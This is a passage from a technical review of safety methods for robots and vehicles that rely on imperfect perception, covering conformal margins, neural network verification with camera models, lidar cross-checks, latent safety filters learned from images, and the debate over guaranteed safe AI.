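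With synthetic data generation included, each planning step took just under half a second to compute, while the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second. The errors were in predictions of the obstacles' motion, and the simulation had no camera. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work.

### Updating the controller in small steps

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with shifts that the robot itself causes. In its main example, a pedestrian reacts to a car, so the prediction errors depend on how the car drives. The engineers start with a radius around the predicted path that they know is large enough. They run the car with this radius many times, measure the conformal quantile q of the errors, and choose a smaller radius for the next round.

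The smaller radius changes the car's plan, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour. The method assumes a known limit κ on this effect: if the radius changes by one metre, the errors grow by at most κ metres. The next radius r′ therefore has to satisfy r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|, where r is the current radius. When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation with one controlled quadcopter and five others, the first radius was 8 m, κ was 0.6 and the measured quantile was 1.31 m. The next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, and after five updates it was about 1 m. The simulated car's final radius was about 0.78 m, and its coverage met the 90% target throughout. When the researchers recalibrated in each round but left out the term with κ, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds.

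Engineers would find it hard to meet these assumptions in traffic. They would have to know how strongly pedestrians can react to a car, start with a radius that is already safe, and repeat the situation hundreds of times per round. The proof that the radius converges also requires κ to be below one third. The radius still converged in the quadcopter test with κ = 0.6, but that test was easy, since the other aircraft also avoided collisions and even the methods without a valid guarantee had no collisions.

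The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extends the approach to barrier filters with a learned model of motion. Applying it to perception would require a limit on how much the perception error can change when the robot's path changes slightly, but a detector that abruptly drops bounding boxes has no such limit.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) directly limits how far a new controller can depart from one known to be safe. Each action recorded from the safe controller is weighted by the ratio of the new controller's probability of choosing it to the safe controller's. Conformal calibration then sets a cap on this ratio, which the new controller must stay within.

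They tested this on active learning, in which a program chooses what data to collect next, and on the design of biological molecules. In both cases, the probability of each action is known. A barrier filter usually returns one exact command, so the ratio of a command's probability under a new filter to its probability under the old one is often zero or undefined. Even with a randomised controller, these ratios multiply over a run. If each of 100 steps is up to 5% more likely under the new controller, the whole run may be up to about 130 times more likely, and a few calibration runs could dominate the estimate.

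### Margins that adapt during the run

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no limit on the shift. The software checks after each step whether the true value lay inside the margin, and corrects the margin accordingly. In one simple version,

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − ε)

where e_t is 1 if the margin failed at step t and 0 otherwise, ε is the target failure rate, and η sets the size of the correction. With ε = 1%, a failure widens the margin by 0.99η and a success narrows it by 0.01η. Adding up these changes over T steps shows that the average failure rate differs from ε by exactly (q_T − q_0)/(ηT), where q_0 and q_T are the first and last margins. If the margin stays within fixed limits, this difference shrinks towards zero however the data change.

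*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines this kind of updating with barrier functions for systems whose motion noise is unknown. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) aims to be less conservative by dropping the usual requirement that the interval be symmetric around the prediction.

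The guarantee limits the average failure rate over a long run. Ten failures in the first ten steps followed by 990 successes meet a 1% target over 1,000 steps, but the later successes do not make up for hitting someone at step three. Rahaman and colleagues therefore object that adaptive methods do not ensure safety at each moment. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) likewise write that such methods generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control.

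Adaptive updating also requires the robot to obtain the true value soon after each estimate. This is feasible for motion predictions, because the robot can compare a pedestrian's predicted position with the measured one a second later. It is much harder for errors in perception itself. If the detector misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects them, the software has nothing to compare its output with, so it records a success and narrows the margin.

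## Formal verification of the perception component

Conformal bounds come from measured errors, so they can fail when a robot leaves the conditions in which engineers collected the data. A neural network verifier works from the network's weights instead. Its user specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that the network f maps every input in X, including those nobody has tested, to an output in Y.

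X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier passes the whole set through the network at once. At each layer it computes bounds that contain every possible value. Suppose a tiny network receives the brightness p of one pixel, between 0 and 1, and outputs max(0, p) − max(0, p − 0.5). The true output never exceeds 0.5. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets 0 to 1 for the first and 0 to 0.5 for the second, which gives −0.5 to 1 for the output. These bounds are correct but loose, because the largest first term and the smallest second term never occur at the same p. If the verifier splits the range of p into ten equal pieces and bounds each one, the upper bound falls to 0.6.

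A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or no answer because its bounds are too loose. Splitting the problem into smaller parts settles more cases but takes more computing time.

### What a proof about one photograph covers

In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verified a network with about 660,000 parameters that marks 23 fixed points on a parked aircraft in a 64 × 64-pixel image. Other software uses these points to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the camera.

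Each input set contains every weighted average of a photograph and up to four altered copies, which have people, vehicles and other objects found at airports pasted into them. An output is acceptable if the joint movement of the 23 points stays within a limit, since the position estimate depends on all of them. An optimisation program then searches the verifier's bounds for an output that breaks the limit. If none exists, the network is robust on the whole set.

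At the loosest tolerance (10 degrees in rotation and 20 m in distance), the method proved robustness for 97% to 99.5% of the photographs when the pasted objects did not touch the aircraft. When they overlapped it, the method proved robustness for 95% with one altered copy and 52% with four. At a tenth of that tolerance, the network was accurate enough on 97 of the 200 unaltered photographs, and the method proved robustness for at most 10% of those. Random sampling found no violation in about 89% of the same cases, so loose bounds probably explain most of the unproved cases. An earlier method, which checked each point separately, proved about half the cases without overlap at the loosest tolerance and none at the stricter ones.

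These proofs cover only the images in the input set. If one copy shows a person on the left and another shows a person on the right, their average contains two half-transparent people, and no average contains one solid person in the middle. Luo and Liu also verified brightness changes, but only up to 2 levels out of 255, much less than a passing cloud causes.

A safety filter needs a broader statement, such as "for all images of a runway from this position, the distance error is below one metre". Nobody can define that set of images for a real camera, so engineers test perception contracts on data. A proof requires a camera model, which represents the camera and the scene mathematically and produces images from positions. Engineers can derive this model from geometry or train it on images.

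### Markings with known geometry

Runway markings and road signs are flat and have standard dimensions. If engineers also know the camera's focal length and resolution, they can calculate where each corner of a marking will appear in the image. A corner v appears at the pixel given by K(Rv + T), divided by its third coordinate. Here K is the camera matrix, and R and T are the rotation and shift between the marking and the camera. This calculation reverses the back-projection that a robot uses to turn pixels into points in space.

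Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use this geometry, without a trained network, to calculate a set of camera poses (positions and orientations) that must contain the true one. They divide the possible poses into thousands of small boxes. For each box, they calculate in advance every pixel that the marking could occupy from any pose in the box. When a new image arrives, the software discards each box whose poses could not have produced the marking's pixels, then trims the remaining boxes using the positions of the marking's corners.

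For each type of runway marking, the calculated set contained the true pose in all 100 simulated views. It also contained the true pose in all 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign, taken from 0.5 to 1.5 m away with an event camera, which records changes in brightness and picks out edges well. The calculation took an average of 2.1 to 3.4 seconds per image, during which an airliner on approach covers about 150 to 240 metres. The program was written in MATLAB and could run much faster.

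The sets are less precise than they appear. After noise removal, the set for the sign occupied 1.17% of the original volume of poses. But a pose has six dimensions, so if the reduction were spread evenly, each position and angle would still have almost half its original range, because 0.0117 is roughly 0.48 to the sixth power.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, keep a neural network and prove a limit on its error. They use the geometric model to generate training images, then test the trained network on a regular grid of poses. Their theorem extends the result to the poses in between:

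error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, L₂ limits how fast the network's output changes with the image, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image.

The certified error limits for the sign, at distances of 0.35 to 1.5 m, were 434 mm in position and 21.8 degrees in rotation. Of the position limit, 375 mm is the largest error on a grid of 1.6 million poses. For a runway model 0.3 m long, at 1.2 to 4 m, the limits were 2,033 mm and 31.5 degrees. At the near end of both ranges, the permitted position error is larger than the distance to the target. A measurement-robust barrier filter with such a bound would keep the robot far from anything it needed to approach.

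The median error for the sign was much smaller, at 57 mm. The four classical geometric methods that usually found a pose were more accurate, with medians of about 4 to 11 mm. But these four gave no usable answer for 14% to 30% of the poses, and some of their answers had the orientation wrong by more than 60 degrees. The network always gave an answer, and its largest rotation error in this test was 11.5 degrees. A safety proof depends on the worst case, so the network is more useful here despite its larger median error.

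However, the theorem assumes that a small camera movement changes the image by a proportionally small amount, and the calculation sets L₁ to 1. This assumption fails because every pixel in these images is either black or white, so an arbitrarily small movement can flip one, and no finite L₁ exists. The effect on the bound may be small, since with the sign network's L₂ of 0.165, a thousand unexpected flipped pixels would add only about 5 mm. Santa Cruz and colleagues also set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid gave the same image, but poses between grid points still could.

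| | Ladner and colleagues | Santa Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certified result | A set of poses for each image | One error limit for a whole region |
| Trained network | None | Estimates the pose |
| Time per image | 2.1 to 3.4 s | About 4 ms for 27 regions |
| Noise allowed | Up to a fixed number of wrong pixels, none missing along the target's edges | Up to a fixed number of wrong pixels |

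Both methods require the whole target to be visible. The method by Santa Cruz and colleagues allows other objects in the image if few of their pixels fall where the target could appear, but a large object in front of the target or a sudden lighting change violates its conditions. They also give a detection procedure that, under the theorem's assumptions, finds the target in every noise-free image that contains it. This guarantee against missed objects is rare, but it relies on knowing the target's exact shape, and objects such as pedestrians and fallen branches have no standard dimensions.

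### Learned camera models

For scenes without simple geometry, researchers train a network to produce the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues introduced this approach in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), which considers an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from wing-camera images, and a simple controller steers. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centre line.

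*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) summarises the method. Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator, on pictures from a flight simulator. The GAN's inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading and two further numbers, called latents, which account for differences between pictures taken from the same position. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN. Joining this smaller network to the perception network gives a single network that ordinary verifiers can analyse, with positions as input and estimates as output. The images had only 8 × 16 pixels.

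The user of such a model must choose a range for the latents, but the latents have no physical meaning. An airport cannot tell from a proof for latents between −0.8 and 0.8 whether the proof covers conditions at dusk.

*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables, so its model produces exactly one image for each state. It applies the model to three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and a later version adds a braking car. The networks are small. Their layer sizes imply about 31,000 parameters for the image generator and 37,000 for the controller, whereas the object detector YOLOv8x has about 68 million.

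Without the latents, the calculated sets of possible states were 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. Within a fixed computing budget, the later version left 1% of the starting states undecided for a car climbing a hill, 8% for the pole and 56% for the braking car. The proofs covered 20 control steps, which is two seconds for the braking car. But a model with one image per state leaves out changes in light and weather, so the tighter results cover fewer conditions.

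Akinwande and colleagues reintroduce the variation through latents that engineers can interpret. Each latent is a physical quantity, such as a lighting setting, with a stated range. The proof allows every latent to take any value in its range at every step, so at 20 steps a second, it covers lighting that changes completely from one step to the next. Real lighting varies less than this, so the proof is conservative.

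Their main test is a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32-pixel image, and a second network sets the brakes from that estimate and the car's exact speed. The test divides distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Cai, Fan and Bak introduced this test in 2025 with a GAN as the camera model. The similarity score in the table compares generated images with held-out simulator images, where 1 means identical.

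| Camera model and verifier | Similarity | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Settling every greyscale cell took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The colour result took 550 hours, and almost all its undecided cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. Most of the failures have little to do with perception, because the modelled car can slow down by at most 7.9 m/s². In about 3,150 cells, it is already too close and too fast to stop even if it brakes fully at once.

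The colour test also used a simpler perception network in place of the original. In ten hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network, which had an average distance error of 0.38 m. With the original network, whose error was 0.17 m, it proved only ten cells safe. At present, engineers who want a proof may have to accept less accurate perception.

### Why the calculated sets grow

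A proof about driving has to cover many steps, and any overestimate in one step's bounds carries over into the next. In the lane example used for perception contracts, the car removes half its perceived offset at each step. With perfect perception, offsets between −1 and 1 shrink to between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds the offset and the correction separately allows any correction between −0.5 and 0.5 to be subtracted from any offset between −1 and 1, so its bounds widen to −1.5 and 1.5. After 20 steps they are about ±3,300, although the real car is practically on the centre line.

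The verifier's calculation no longer includes the fact that a car further to the right also steers further to the left. Practical tools preserve many such relationships but lose some in each nonlinear layer. When the control loop includes a camera, the calculation has to pass through the image generator and the perception network at every step.

Geng and colleagues measured how much of the excess came from the vision networks. They compared the verifier's sets with sets computed from the sampled range of the controller's output instead of the bound on it. The vision networks accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess on average. Their share rose from 36–62% for the smallest sets of starting states to 83–96% for the largest, because a wider range of positions produces a wider range of images.

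Verifiers can avoid some of this growth by working backwards. Akinwande and colleagues calculate which states could lead to a collision within the remaining time, then check whether the car can reach any of them. This settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe greyscale cells.

### Does the camera model match the camera?

The braking proof is complete for the greyscale GAN, which is also the least faithful camera model in the study by similarity score. It reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses much of its structure. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their camera models to a camera. They also trained and tested the models only on simulated images.

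A higher similarity score would not by itself extend the proof to real images. The proof covers a real image only if the model can generate exactly that image. A model with two state variables and a few latents can produce only a small fraction of all possible images, and sensor noise alone puts almost every photograph outside that set. The geometric methods handle this by allowing a fixed number of wrong pixels. A learned model could include a similar allowance, but this would enlarge the input sets and make verification harder.

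A generated image need not match the real one exactly if the controller reacts to both in the same way. Geng and colleagues train their generator to reproduce the controller's actions as well as the pictures. On the hill-climbing task, a generator trained only on pictures had a low image error, yet the simulated car's path differed from the real one by 3.05% of the range of states. Training on actions as well reduced this to 0.07%. Image similarity is therefore a poor test of whether a proof will transfer. However, the revised generator is fitted to one controller, so engineers would have to repeat the comparison after retraining that controller.

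The December 2025 version of the work by Geng and colleagues proposes a statistical method for extending safety guarantees from the model to the real system. The researchers run both from the same random starting states and measure how far their paths diverge. They use conformal prediction to turn these differences into a margin, then enlarge the calculated sets by that margin. If the enlarged sets are still safe, a new run of the real system is safe with the chosen probability. The later version drops this step, states that its certificates hold only for the model, and leaves extending them to the real system for future work.

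Even with the margin, the number of real runs would limit the strength of the guarantee. If none of the 99 runs needed for a 1% failure rate ended in an accident, those runs alone would support the same figure under the same assumptions, without a camera model or verifier. The model still has some value because engineers can reuse the margin to check other requirements without driving again.

Camera models are easier to justify when engineers use them to find failures. If the verifier finds a starting state and lighting that lead to a crash, testers can recreate those conditions in a better simulator or on a test track. They don't need to trust the model, because the test shows whether the failure is real.

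### Checking the network against a simpler detector

Another approach leaves the network unverified and adds a separate detector that engineers can analyse. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues examined a conventional algorithm for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The algorithm removes ground points and groups neighbouring points into obstacles. It has no trained parts and does not classify the obstacles. The researchers derived strict limits on what the algorithm can detect, which depend on the obstacle and the properties of the sensor.

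The reasoning is mostly geometry. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 0.21 m apart at 30 m and 0.42 m apart at 60 m. An upright obstacle 0.5 m tall is certain to reflect at least two beams at 30 m, but perhaps only one at 60 m. If the algorithm needs two beams to detect an obstacle, engineers can rely on it to detect this one only up to about 36 m. A car travelling at 15 m/s can stop within 30 m if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s².

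*Perception Simplex* (2024), by the same group, builds a safety system on this detector. The car drives using its usual neural networks while the simple algorithm runs in parallel. If the algorithm finds an obstacle in the car's path that the networks missed, the system treats this as a fault and brakes when there is a risk of collision. In software-in-the-loop simulations, the system tolerated missed obstacles predictably, within the limits of the analysis.

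This method deals with missed objects more directly than the others in this section, because it works for any kind of obstacle that is large enough. It also doesn't require engineers to model every image, but they do have to assume that the laser light comes back. Glass, very dark surfaces and heavy rain can break this assumption, and a steep road can cause errors in the step that removes the ground. The method doesn't cover small obstacles at long range, so the car has to drive more slowly or engineers have to accept that risk. The algorithm may also report harmless objects and cause unnecessary braking.

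A run-time monitor, by contrast, checks the network's inputs or outputs for signs that the network's estimate may be wrong, such as images unlike the training data or objects that vanish between frames. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Based Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) connects such a monitor to a controller that always keeps a fallback plan that does not need the perception system. The method uses conformal prediction to set the alarm so that it goes off with a chosen probability when perception errors exceed what the controller can tolerate. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone tested it on simulated aircraft taxiing.

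The monitor's guarantee is statistical and depends on its calibration data, while the lidar analysis depends on physical conditions that engineers can check more directly. Monitors are also weakest when a network gives a wrong output with high confidence on an ordinary-looking image. But they work with cameras alone and can warn of errors that lidar does not reveal, such as a misread sign.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

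There is also a much wider debate about whether a safety proof can rest on a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. ARIA, a British research funding agency, started a £59 million programme to develop the idea. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the proposal, also co-wrote the study of stochastic world models.

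Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. He said that for the threats that worry people most, nobody can build a sufficiently detailed model or measure the starting conditions well enough. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She replied that supporters of the approach do not claim a model must describe everything, that engineers already rely on simplified models of bridges and aircraft, and that a model can include its own uncertainty.

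The results on perception support Dickson's objection for open environments. Proofs are becoming easier to find: researchers left 38% of the greyscale braking problem undecided in 2025 and had solved all of it by 2026. The evidence that models match the camera has not improved in the same way. For learned models, it still comes from average similarity or sampled runs, even for 32 × 32-pixel images of one stationary obstacle. A model of how an advanced AI system affects society would have to represent far more, and researchers would have fewer chances to compare it with reality.

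Ammann's answer holds up better in narrow settings. Engineers can measure a road sign, calibrate a camera, count its faulty pixels and test the spacing of laser beams. Proofs built on models of these things have explicit conditions that someone can check before relying on the result. But they cover much less than a vehicle needs to detect, since most of what it must avoid is not a standard marking and may not reflect a laser.

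## Filters whose constraint is itself learned from images

Every filter described so far needs a function that measures how far the robot is from an accident. A distance is enough for collisions, but nobody can write down such a function for many household accidents. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, whether they fall out depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets lie inside it and how fast the gripper moves. Even with perfect measurements, engineers would need a formula for all the states that count as a spill and a model of how a soft bag full of loose pieces behaves. Toppling crockery and tearing paper pose the same difficulty.

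A person can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter that learns its constraint from such judgements, using images that people have labelled as safe or failed.

### From labelled images to a filter

The filter has four learned parts:

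- The encoder compresses the current camera images and the arm's own position readings into a list of numbers z, the latent state.
- The dynamics model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. Together with the encoder, it forms a world model.
- The failure classifier ℓ(z) returns a negative number if the latent state looks like a failure and a positive number otherwise.
- The value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid a failure. It comes with a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value.

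The classifier alone would act too late, because it recognises a spill only once the sweets are on the table. The value function looks ahead. If the dynamics model makes a single prediction for each action, V satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

V is therefore negative if the robot has already failed or if every available action leads to a state where V is negative. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses the same recursion, but here the software computes it on futures that the world model predicts. In one simulated run, a robot pushed over two blocks. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

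At run time, the latent filter switches to its fallback policy when V at the predicted next latent state is at or below a small threshold, much as an ordinary reachability filter does.

### What remains of the reachability guarantee

Classical reachability guarantees that a system never fails if it starts outside the set of states from which failure is unavoidable and follows the safe policy, as Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) recall in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. The guarantee assumes a known state, a failure set specified by the designers, a correct model of motion and an exact value function. The latent filter replaces all four with learned estimates. The latent state is too large to compute the value function exactly. It has 544 numbers in one of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, while grid methods can handle about six. The filter therefore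 uses reinforcement learning to approximate the value function by trial and error inside the world model.

Classical reachability is computed for the worst disturbance, but when the world model predicts several possible futures, the latent filter also differs in that it averages over them. If an action leads to a value of +1 with 90% probability and −1 with 10% probability, the average is 0.8 and the filter allows the action, even though the worst case is −1.

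Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances. Even a perfect solution would protect the robot only from failures in its own representation of the world. They measured the loss of accuracy on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. Of 250 starting points where the exact controller avoids a collision, the image-based fallback policy succeeded in 240, and a learned policy that received the true state succeeded in 246. Learning from images reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the 2,000 training drives covered the small arena thoroughly.

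### The bag of sweets

For the main hardware experiment, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories of a robot arm near an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. To test the filter, they also trained a task policy that had not learned to avoid spills. Its training demonstrations showed a person lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out.

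With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. Fifteen runs are few, and the filtered result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a spill rate of about 51%. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, dropped a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

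The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two of three kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised these as similar bags, but the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### Imagined escapes from danger

A world model's errors can also hide danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car with two forbidden regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted the images from a drive into that region, they showed the car jumping to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions rates the drive as safe. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it searches for actions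 with high predicted values and may find those whose predicted values are too high.

Seo and colleagues added several small networks that each predict the next latent state. As in ATOM-CBF's Deep Ensemble, they treated disagreement among the networks as a sign of unfamiliar inputs. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted step as a failure, so the value function learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known accidents.

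The test task was Jenga, in which a robot arm has to pull a block out of a tower and place it on top. The 720 training trajectories consisted of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. When 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse were replayed, 82% still ended in failure with the original latent filter and 8% with the new one, even though the original was set to intervene at a higher value.

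A replayed failure has no task to complete, so this test does not measure how much useful behaviour the filter blocks. A simulated task with 1,000 starting positions gives some idea. Failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the original filter and 20% with the new one, but the share of runs that neither failed nor finished rose from 1% to 8%.

Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold using conformal prediction on 30 held-out Jenga trajectories, and the only guarantee concerns this threshold. With 90% probability, at least 90% of the steps in a new trajectory of the familiar kind stay below it. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar steps the filter fails to flag, which is what the tower's safety depends on. Seo and colleagues claim no guarantee for the system as a whole.

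### Adapting to wrong predictions

Networks trained on the same data can agree with one another and all be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car crossing a slippery patch, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. A filter by Huriot and colleagues also failed. It becomes more cautious when the value function conflicts with an updated estimate of the same value, but here both came from the same wrong model and agreed.

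Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the new prediction and uses the lowest value it finds. When the predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter intervenes less.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each filter under three conditions, for a total of 480 hardware runs. Under familiar conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the robot suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter and Huriot and colleagues' filter prevented few failures, while the disagreement-based filter and the new one still prevented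 many. When the images arrived ten steps (about two thirds of a second) late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, the limit is 62% of the steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The theorem covers errors in latent states, not where the tomato lands. Cao and Bansal say that their method provides no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter's interventions may violate the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

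In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger result with a planner that calibrates both the prediction error and the failure classifier. The planner calculates a tube of latent states that should contain the robot's future trajectory and keeps the whole tube inside the region the classifier accepts. It divides the permitted failure probability for a run equally among the steps.

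Because people or a simulator label the calibration images by what happened in the scene, this approach is partly tied to the physical world. However, the guarantee assumes that the classifier's errors under the planner are exchangeable with its calibration errors. Nath and colleagues collect varied random runs to support this assumption, but a planner that searches for states the classifier accepts may also find states the classifier accepts by mistake.

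### Properties the camera cannot show

Comparing predictions with images does not help if the images do not show the property the constraint depends on. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. It succeeded in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but failed in 17 of 20 with colour alone.

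To detect this problem before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an image X reveals about the safety label Y:

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share of the uncertainty that the image removes is 0 if the image is useless and 1 if it determines the label. A simple classifier on the encoder's output gives a lower estimate of this share, which was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem with colour images, because the classifier labelled 87% of them correctly even though its average accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes was only 63%.

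Their remedy uses the infrared camera only during training, when the world model receives colour images and has to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. The new filter used colour alone at run time and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The estimated share of information did not improve (it was 0.15), because no training can add the temperature to a colour image. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not detect when the wax was getting too hot. The new filter therefore lifted the pan earlier, and at more varied temperatures, than the filter with infrared. This caution worked in the trials, but they covered only one pan and one hotplate and do not prove that it will always work.

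In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A spill was visible on camera but could not be predicted from the images. With colour images alone, the world model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to calibrate the filter, aiming to let through at most 12% of the movements that would spill rice.

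With a full bottle, the calibrated filter let 7 of 50 pours go ahead, whether or not it also had a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, it allowed 60% of pours with the touch sensor and only 18% without it. This guarantee does apply to physical spills, assuming new pours are exchangeable with the calibration pours. That assumption is fairly plausible because each trial ended at the filter's first intervention, so the filter could not change what the robot saw beforehand.

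### When safe and unsafe states look the same

The encoder can also discard information that the camera does provide. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder that keeps only x₁. In one version, the system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is nonnegative, and x₂ grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per second without affecting x₁. If both variables start at zero and the command is zero, the system stays safe. If x₂ starts at 0.01, the system becomes unsafe after about 4.6 seconds.

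The latent states and commands are identical in both runs, and the world model predicts them perfectly, so an error monitor like Cao and Bansal's would read zero throughout. Mootz and colleagues prove that no calculation based on the latent states and commands can distinguish the two runs.

They also prove when a latent barrier does protect the physical system. If the barrier meets its conditions and does not overstate safety at a chosen reference state for each latent value, then

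h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

L limits how steeply the barrier changes, γ is the largest error of the latent dynamics model, and α is the constant in the barrier condition. D is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below the reference among reachable states with the same latent value. Designers can add this total to the barrier as a margin and check the barrier condition again, which gives a proof about the physical system. But to calculate γ and D they need the true states, which nobody has for an object like a bag of sweets.

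*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) presents a method that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. It starts from the premise that a filter which receives only the latent state and the proposed action must treat two physical states with the same latent state alike. If the action is safe in one and hazardous in the other, the filter either accepts a hazard or refuses a safe action. A better classifier cannot change this. A second encoder can help only if the image contains information that distinguishes the two states and the first encoder discarded it.

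Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must reject at least this share of the safe actions. For example, if a cell contains 30 safe actions and one hazard, the filter must reject all 30 safe actions.

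One experiment compared three ways of using the safety labels in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal past a randomly placed block. The first trained a classifier on an unchanged world model, the second added the labels to the world model's training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. All three filters were calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
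|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Added to world model training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

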